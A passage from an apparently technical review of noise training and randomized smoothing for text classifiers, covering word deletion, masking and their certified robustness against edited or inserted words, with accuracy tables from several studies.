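This explains why noise on the opinion words shifts weight to genre. With $n_1 = 0.5$, the original weights of 1 on the opinion words and 0 on genre have no avoidable error but a penalty of 0.5. Weights of 0.42 and 0.47 have an error of 0.12 and a penalty of 0.09, for a total of 0.21. Spreading the weight over the two correlated features gives a lower total, even though genre has nothing to do with the rating.

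### Deleting words at random

For text, a more natural kind of noise is to delete words. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, and Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, analysed a version called blankout or dropout noise. It sets each word's count $x_{ij}$ in text $i$ to zero with probability $\delta$ and otherwise divides it by $1-\delta$, which keeps the average count unchanged. The variance of the noisy count is then

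$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,x_{ij}^2$$

Van der Maaten and colleagues used such formulas to train classifiers without making noisy copies. For some kinds of linear classifier, they could directly calculate the average loss over infinitely many copies, so training time depended only on the number of original texts. Their method prepares a classifier for average deletions, whereas Globerson and Roweis had prepared their spam filter for the worst possible ones.

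For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, Wager and colleagues showed that training on the noisy counts adds approximately this penalty:

$$R(w) \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_i\sum_j p_i(1-p_i)\,x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that text $i$ is positive. A word's weight adds to the penalty only in texts that contain the word, and it adds less when the prediction is confident, because $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest at $p_i = 0.5$ and approaches zero as $p_i$ approaches 0 or 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, a word that has a weight of 2 and occurs once in a text adds 0.48 to the penalty if the text's probability is 0.6, and 0.095 if it is 0.95.

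Deletion noise therefore puts little penalty on the weights of rare but informative words. Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 useful features, each active only 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active. On examples with at least one active useful feature, accuracy was 73% with deletion noise and 66% with an ordinary penalty on squared weights. On six real text collections, accuracy was 0.6 to 1.9 points higher with deletion noise than with the ordinary penalty.

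The penalty contains no labels, so Wager and colleagues could estimate it more accurately using unlabelled texts. But it therefore penalizes a word that justifies the label in the same way as one that merely accompanies it. An actor's name that occurs in 0.3% of reviews, nearly all of them positive, is a rare and predictive feature, so uniform deletion would probably let the classifier keep a large weight on it.

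### Why text strains these formulas

Bishop assumed that the noise is small, averages zero and is uncorrelated between inputs. Changes to words break all three assumptions. The word "good" can't be moved 1% of the way towards "lamp", so the change is rarely small, and a network's slope at "good" may be little help in predicting its output at "lamp". Replacing a word lowers one word's count and raises another's, so the noise in the two counts is correlated. An attached string only adds words, so its average effect on the counts is positive.

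Rescaling the counts that survive deletion corrects the average in a model based on word counts. A network that reads words in order has no equivalent operation, because a sentence can't contain a fraction of a word. The formula for logistic regression is an approximation, and Wager and colleagues found that it tends to underestimate the true penalty when predictions are very confident.

In deep networks, the penalty formulas describe only part of what dropout does. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated two effects in controlled experiments. One is the change in the average training objective, which the formulas describe. The other comes from the randomness of individual training steps and resembles the effect of training on small batches of examples.

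Deletion can also make the label wrong, as when deleting "not" from "not funny" reverses the meaning. Van der Maaten and colleagues justify deletion by noting that removing a few words from a document rarely changes its topic. This assumption is safer for news stories than for short reviews.

### Finding the relevant words

One objection to targeted noise is that developers rarely know which words are relevant. If they had a reliable list of irrelevant words, they could just remove those words instead of adding noise. Having people mark the relevant words in every training text is expensive, and relevance depends on context. For example, "cold" is a complaint about soup but a plain description of ice cream.

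Kaushik and colleagues tried attention and saliency as automatic substitutes for human marks. Attention is the set of weights a network uses to combine information from different words, and saliency is a score based on gradients like those Feng and colleagues used. Neither reproduced the human pattern. The SVM scored 75.9% on Yelp after training on reviews with every high-attention word replaced, and 74.4% after training on reviews with all the remaining words replaced instead. The mismatch with the human pattern makes sense if attention and saliency measure which words a network uses, since a network that relies on "horror" will give "horror" a high score.

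Training on the edited reviews needs no noise. The word "horror" appears in both an original review and its edited version, which have opposite labels, so it stops predicting either label. BERT trained on 1,700 originals and their edited versions scored 86.6% on Yelp and 82.8% on tweets, compared with 84.3% and 72.6% after training on 3,400 unedited reviews. Four programs that automatically reverse a review's sentiment did worse than the human editors. BERT trained with their edits scored between 77.1% and 84.7% on Yelp and between 62.7% and 79.3% on tweets.

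In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a small classifier to label words as spurious or genuine. Their example of a spurious word is "Spielberg", which correlates with positive reviews but doesn't express a positive opinion. The classifier used estimates of how much each word affects the label when the rest of the text is comparable. It worked with few labelled words and could carry over to new subjects. Using it to select features improved accuracy on the texts that spurious cues affected most.

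Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* that such estimates can understate a word's effect when other words express the same sentiment. Deleting "superb" from "a superb, moving, wonderful film" leaves the review just as positive, so the word seems to have almost no effect. They therefore estimate two probabilities for each word. The probability of necessity is the chance that the sentiment would change if the word were removed, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that it would change if the word were added to a sentence without it. "Superb" is not necessary in this example, but adding it to "a film about a lighthouse" would probably make that sentence positive.

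Wang and Culotta used their sorted words to select features, and Cheng and colleagues used theirs to train a classifier on contrasting examples. Neither method was designed to choose which words to replace with noise. Kaushik and colleagues suggest checking any such method by replacing the words it picks out with noise, then replacing all the others, and comparing accuracy on texts from other subjects. The check requires labelled texts from those subjects, which a developer worried about spurious cues should probably collect anyway.

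## Voting over noisy copies, and what the guarantee costs in accuracy

A classifier trained on random noise may still fail on a string that an attacker finds by search, and no number of random tests can rule this out. Randomized smoothing can rule it out for attacks that alter a limited number of words. The program makes many noisy copies of a text, classifies each one and returns the label with the most votes. A large enough majority proves that no change within that limit could reverse the result.

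The network that classifies the copies is called the base classifier. The proof holds for any base classifier, but a network trained on ordinary text rarely gives the correct label a large majority when most of the words are missing. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out in *RS-Del* that smoothing generally performs poorly with conventionally trained classifiers. Developers therefore train the base classifier on texts with the same kind and amount of noise as the copies, which is a very heavy form of label-preserving noise training.

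This training conflicts with rejection training, because many texts that have lost nine-tenths of their words are invalid inputs. A developer who also wants to reject nonsense would probably need a separate check.

### The guarantee for masked words

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, replace randomly chosen words with the mask symbol that BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in during pretraining. Suppose a text has $n$ words, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and an attacker has altered $r$. The chance that a copy keeps none of the altered words is

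$$A = \binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Such a copy is identical to the one the program would have made from the original text by keeping the same positions, so it gets the same label. Only the other copies can change their votes. In the worst case, all of them voted for the winning label before the attack and none do afterwards. If the winning label had a share $p$ of the vote, it therefore keeps at least $p - (1 - A)$, and it is certain to win if

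$$p - (1 - A) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The table applies this to a text of 100 words in which the attacker alters three.

| Words kept in each copy | Chance of avoiding all three altered words | Share of the vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.856 | more than 64.4% |
| 10 | 0.727 | more than 77.3% |
| 20 | 0.508 | more than 99.2% |
| 30 | 0.339 | no share is enough |

Keeping fewer words makes the guarantee easier to obtain, but it also leaves the base classifier less text to work with.

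The program can't classify every possible copy, so it estimates the vote from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound for $p$. A small sample can make a guarantee impossible. If 100 copies all get the same label, the 95% lower bound for $p$ is only about 97%, which is too low for the third row of the table. That row needs about 370 copies, all with the same label.

### What masking cost in practice

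Zeng and colleagues tested a smoothed RoBERTa on 1,000 texts from AG News, a collection of short news items on four topics, and 1,000 from SST-2. They reported the median number of words per text that an attacker could alter without changing a correct prediction.

| Share of words masked | Accuracy, AG News | Reported median, AG News | Accuracy, SST-2 | Reported median, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
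| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | – | – |

Without smoothing, RoBERTa scored about 94% on both AG News and SST-2. Masking 90% of the words lowered accuracy by about 3 points on AG News but reduced it to the level of guessing on SST-2. A news item usually contains many words that indicate its topic, while the sentiment of a review sentence may depend on one or two.

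If only one word in a review, such as "love", reveals its sentiment, that word must stay unmasked in more than half of the copies for the vote to give the correct label. But an attacker who alters that word can then change more than half of the votes. So no masking rate can guarantee the label against even one altered word, unless the base classifier happens to label the copies without that word correctly.

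The reported medians are probably one too high. The procedure increases the number of altered words until the condition fails, then returns the number that failed instead of the last one that passed. At a masking rate of 40%, an altered word survives in about 60% of the copies, so only about 40% of the votes are safe and no guarantee is possible, yet the table gives a median of 1. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applied the same masking method to AG News and obtained medians of 2, 4 and 4 at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, where Zeng and colleagues had reported 3, 5 and 5.

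Zeng and colleagues also weakened the guarantee by relaxing the worst-case assumption. They multiply $1-A$ by $\beta$, the share of copies containing altered positions that voted for the winning label before the attack, and they estimate $\beta$ as simply $p$. This estimate is reasonable for words chosen at random, but an attacker chooses which words to alter. With 100 words, 10 kept and three altered, their condition requires only 68.8% of the vote. Suppose the label has 70%, and the attacker picks three words such that every copy containing any of them voted for that label. Altering them could change 27% of all votes and leave the label with 43%. The worst-case condition requires 77.3%, so it would not certify this prediction.

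### Inserted strings and random deletion

The proof for masking compares two texts position by position, so it covers only replaced words in a text of fixed length. Inserting a word at the front moves every later word by one position, so a copy that keeps the same positions now contains different words. A single inserted word therefore voids the guarantee, which is a serious gap for noise-injection tests because attaching a string inserts words.

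Random deletion closes the gap. The program deletes each token with probability $d$, independently of the others, and joins up what is left. If an attacker inserts $m$ tokens, the program deletes all of them with probability $d^m$. The remaining text is then distributed exactly like a noisy copy of the original, so

$$p(x \oplus z) \ge d^m\, p(x)$$

The label is safe if the right-hand side is above one half, regardless of where the attacker puts the tokens or whether they are random or chosen by a search.

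At a deletion rate of 90%, a label needs more than 68.6% of the vote to be safe from three inserted tokens and more than 94.1% to be safe from six. Even a unanimous vote can't guarantee safety from seven, because $0.9^7$ is 0.478, which is below one half.

Huang and colleagues proved that deletion noise also protects against deleted and replaced tokens. For any mixture of $r$ edits, the condition with two labels is

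$$p - 1 + d^r > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A guarantee against three edits at 90% deletion then requires 77.1% of the vote, almost the same as in the masking example. With more than two labels, requiring half of the vote is stricter than necessary, and *CERT-ED* uses the gap between the two leading labels instead. For example, a label with 48% of the vote is safe from one edit at 90% deletion if the runner-up has 20%.

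Guarding against longer inserted strings requires deleting more tokens. To guarantee anything against 40 inserted tokens, the program has to delete more than 98.3% of all tokens, which leaves three or four in a typical copy of a 200-token message.

### How much accuracy deletion costs

Huang and colleagues first tested deletion on Windows programs, which a network classified as malicious or harmless from their raw bytes. Without smoothing, the network was 98.9% accurate on their main collection.

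| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median number of edits covered | Most edits any vote could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The last column follows from the formula. The medians are close to the values in that column, so the vote was nearly unanimous for a typical program. The smoothed classifiers also did well on certified accuracy, the share of test items whose label is both correct and guaranteed not to change under a given number of edits. The best result was 91% at 128 edits.

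Such heavy deletion was possible because the files were very long. The median file had roughly 250,000 bytes, so a copy with 99.5% of them deleted still had more than a thousand. The trade-off was worse on a second collection, where deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

Huang and colleagues compared deletion with masking on five text collections, using RoBERTa as the base classifier. Two of the collections, LUN and SatNews, contain reliable and unreliable news. The table shows the noise level they highlighted for each collection and, in brackets, the median number of edits the guarantee covers. With deletion, the guarantee covers edits of any kind, but with masking it covers only replaced words.

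| Collection | Average words | Noise level | No smoothing | Masking | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.91% (2) | 93.33% (2) |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 86.87% (2) | 88.26% (2) |
| SpamAssassin email | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.65% (6) | 97.81% (6) |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 97.91% (6) | 98.28% (6) |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 90.10% (7) | 92.07% (8) |

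Deletion was more accurate than masking on all four collections of longer texts, even though its guarantee covers more. At a noise level of 95%, accuracy on IMDB was 50% with masking and 85.58% with deletion. Huang and colleagues suggest that large numbers of mask symbols may interfere with the base classifier's predictions.

Film reviews were again the hardest. Their median guarantee of two edits at 90% deletion means that the winning label typically had only about 69% to 77% of the vote, probably because sentiment can depend on a single word.

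The guarantee lowered accuracy on email by only 0.2 points. But it covers just six words, fewer than even the most efficient of Lowd and Meek's padding attacks needed. The smoothed filter may still catch messages with longer padding, but that isn't guaranteed.

A filter can protect against more edits by using different vote thresholds for the two labels. In the malware tests, this raised the median number of edits covered for malicious files to as many as 582 at 99.5% deletion, with the same accuracy. Suppose a spam filter deletes 90% of the words in each copy and blocks a message when more than 10% of its copies vote "spam". A message with a unanimous spam vote then stays blocked after up to 21 inserted words, because the chance that a copy loses all 21 is $0.9^{21}$, or about 0.109. The low threshold also makes the filter more likely to block legitimate mail, so the developer has to check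 how much of that mail gets more than 10% spam votes.

### Resistance to attacks without a guarantee

A smoothed classifier often resists attacks its guarantee does not cover. Huang and colleagues attacked the IMDB classifiers with a program that inserts words. Accuracy under attack was 28.1% without smoothing, 71.1% with deletion and 81.9% with masking, even though masking guarantees nothing against insertions.

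Part of masking's lead may come from the test's time limit. Each attack had ten minutes, and the researchers counted a timeout as a failed attack. The deletion classifier was about three times as fast as the masking one, so an attacker could query it more often in that time. On AG News, an attack called Clare averaged 8,891 queries to the deletion classifier and 4,253 to the masking one. On SatNews, every Clare attack on a smoothed classifier timed out, so those results are weak evidence of robustness.

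Voting can also make a classifier look robust by hiding information from the attacker. Zeng and colleagues used TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, on an AG News classifier that masked only 5% of the words. Accuracy under attack was 68.6% when the copies voted, but 13.2% when the classifier averaged their scores. TextFooler uses small changes in the output to choose its next replacement. With so little masking, the copies nearly always vote alike, so the vote counts barely change until the prediction does. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging the scores when testing a defence, although voting may well help in a deployed system.

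### Noise in hidden layers and copies made of synonyms

Noise can also be added inside the network instead of to the text. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) add random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the outputs of a network's layers. They also mask the words that most influence the prediction, which are the ones an attacker is most likely to have changed.

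On IMDB, BERT's average accuracy under three word-replacement attacks rose from 11.3% with ordinary fine-tuning to 50.1% with the noise alone and 65.1% with masking as well. Clean accuracy also rose, from 90.6% to 91.0% and 92.2%. A higher $\sigma$ makes the classifier more robust but may lower its accuracy.

However, the guarantee has a different form. In the basic version, with noise added only to the input, it covers any change in the numbers representing the text up to a distance of

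$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\right)$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities of the two leading labels and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This distance does not translate into a fixed number of words, because replacing one word may move the representation only slightly or far beyond $R$. It also does not directly cover an attached string, which changes how many word representations there are.

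*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapted smoothing to language models that outsiders can query but not retrain. Since these models can't be trained on masked text, the method tries to make copies that still read like ordinary text. It shortens the input to its most important words, replaces some of them with synonyms, discards copies whose meaning seems to have drifted, and takes a vote over the model's predictions on the rest. With GPT-3.5, the guarantee covered an average of 1.58 word replacements on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for masking. In separate tests with Vicuna, an open language model, clean accuracy was 91.0% on SST-2 and 84.3% on AG News, compared with 84.2% and 82.3% for masking.

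These guarantees are doubtful. The proof assumes that an altered word doesn't affect copies in which the program has replaced it. But the replacement is a synonym of the word it replaces, so changing "good" to "awful" would also change the replacement. The method also counts edits on the shortened text, but one change to the full text could affect which words the shortening step keeps. The guarantee doesn't cover inserted strings.

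Smoothing is also spreading beyond classification. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank texts.

### The cost in model calls

An ordinary classifier runs once per text, but voting runs it once per noisy copy. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose a label and another 5,000 to calculate the guarantee, while *CERT-ED* used 1,000 and 4,000. At 1,000 copies per message, a service that classifies 10,000 messages a day would need 10 million runs a day for the labels alone.

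Deleting words takes less computation than masking them because the copies are shorter. At 90% deletion, 1,000 copies contain about 100 times as many words as the original text, whereas 1,000 masked copies contain 1,000 times as many, counting the mask symbols. *CluCERT* also makes 1,000 copies per text, which can be expensive when a commercial model charges for each call. It ran about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method because it fills the gaps from a synonym list instead of using a language model.

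Moon and colleagues reduce the number of model runs by voting in two stages. They take a small vote first and add a larger one only if a statistical test finds the result too close to call. Developers can also calculate guarantees on a test set before deployment and use fewer copies for everyday predictions, although a small random sample of copies may occasionally return a different label from the full vote.

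### Counting edits when meaning matters

A common objection is that these guarantees count edits and ignore meaning. *RS-Del* gives the example "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier guaranteed to keep its label after any one-word change must be wrong about at least one of them. The digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined had the same fault.

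The objection is much weaker for meaningless attached strings. A classifier should ignore them however long they are, so the number of inserted tokens is a sensible measure of how much it can ignore. A guarantee limited to insertions also does not require the classifier to keep the same prediction when "hates" replaces "likes".

But even that guarantee applies to meaningful words as well as gibberish. If a positive film review is guaranteed to keep its label after any six words are inserted, the classifier must still call it positive when someone adds "Only joking, I hated this film", which reverses the review's meaning. This matters more for sentiment than for topics and spam, where a few added words rarely change the correct label.
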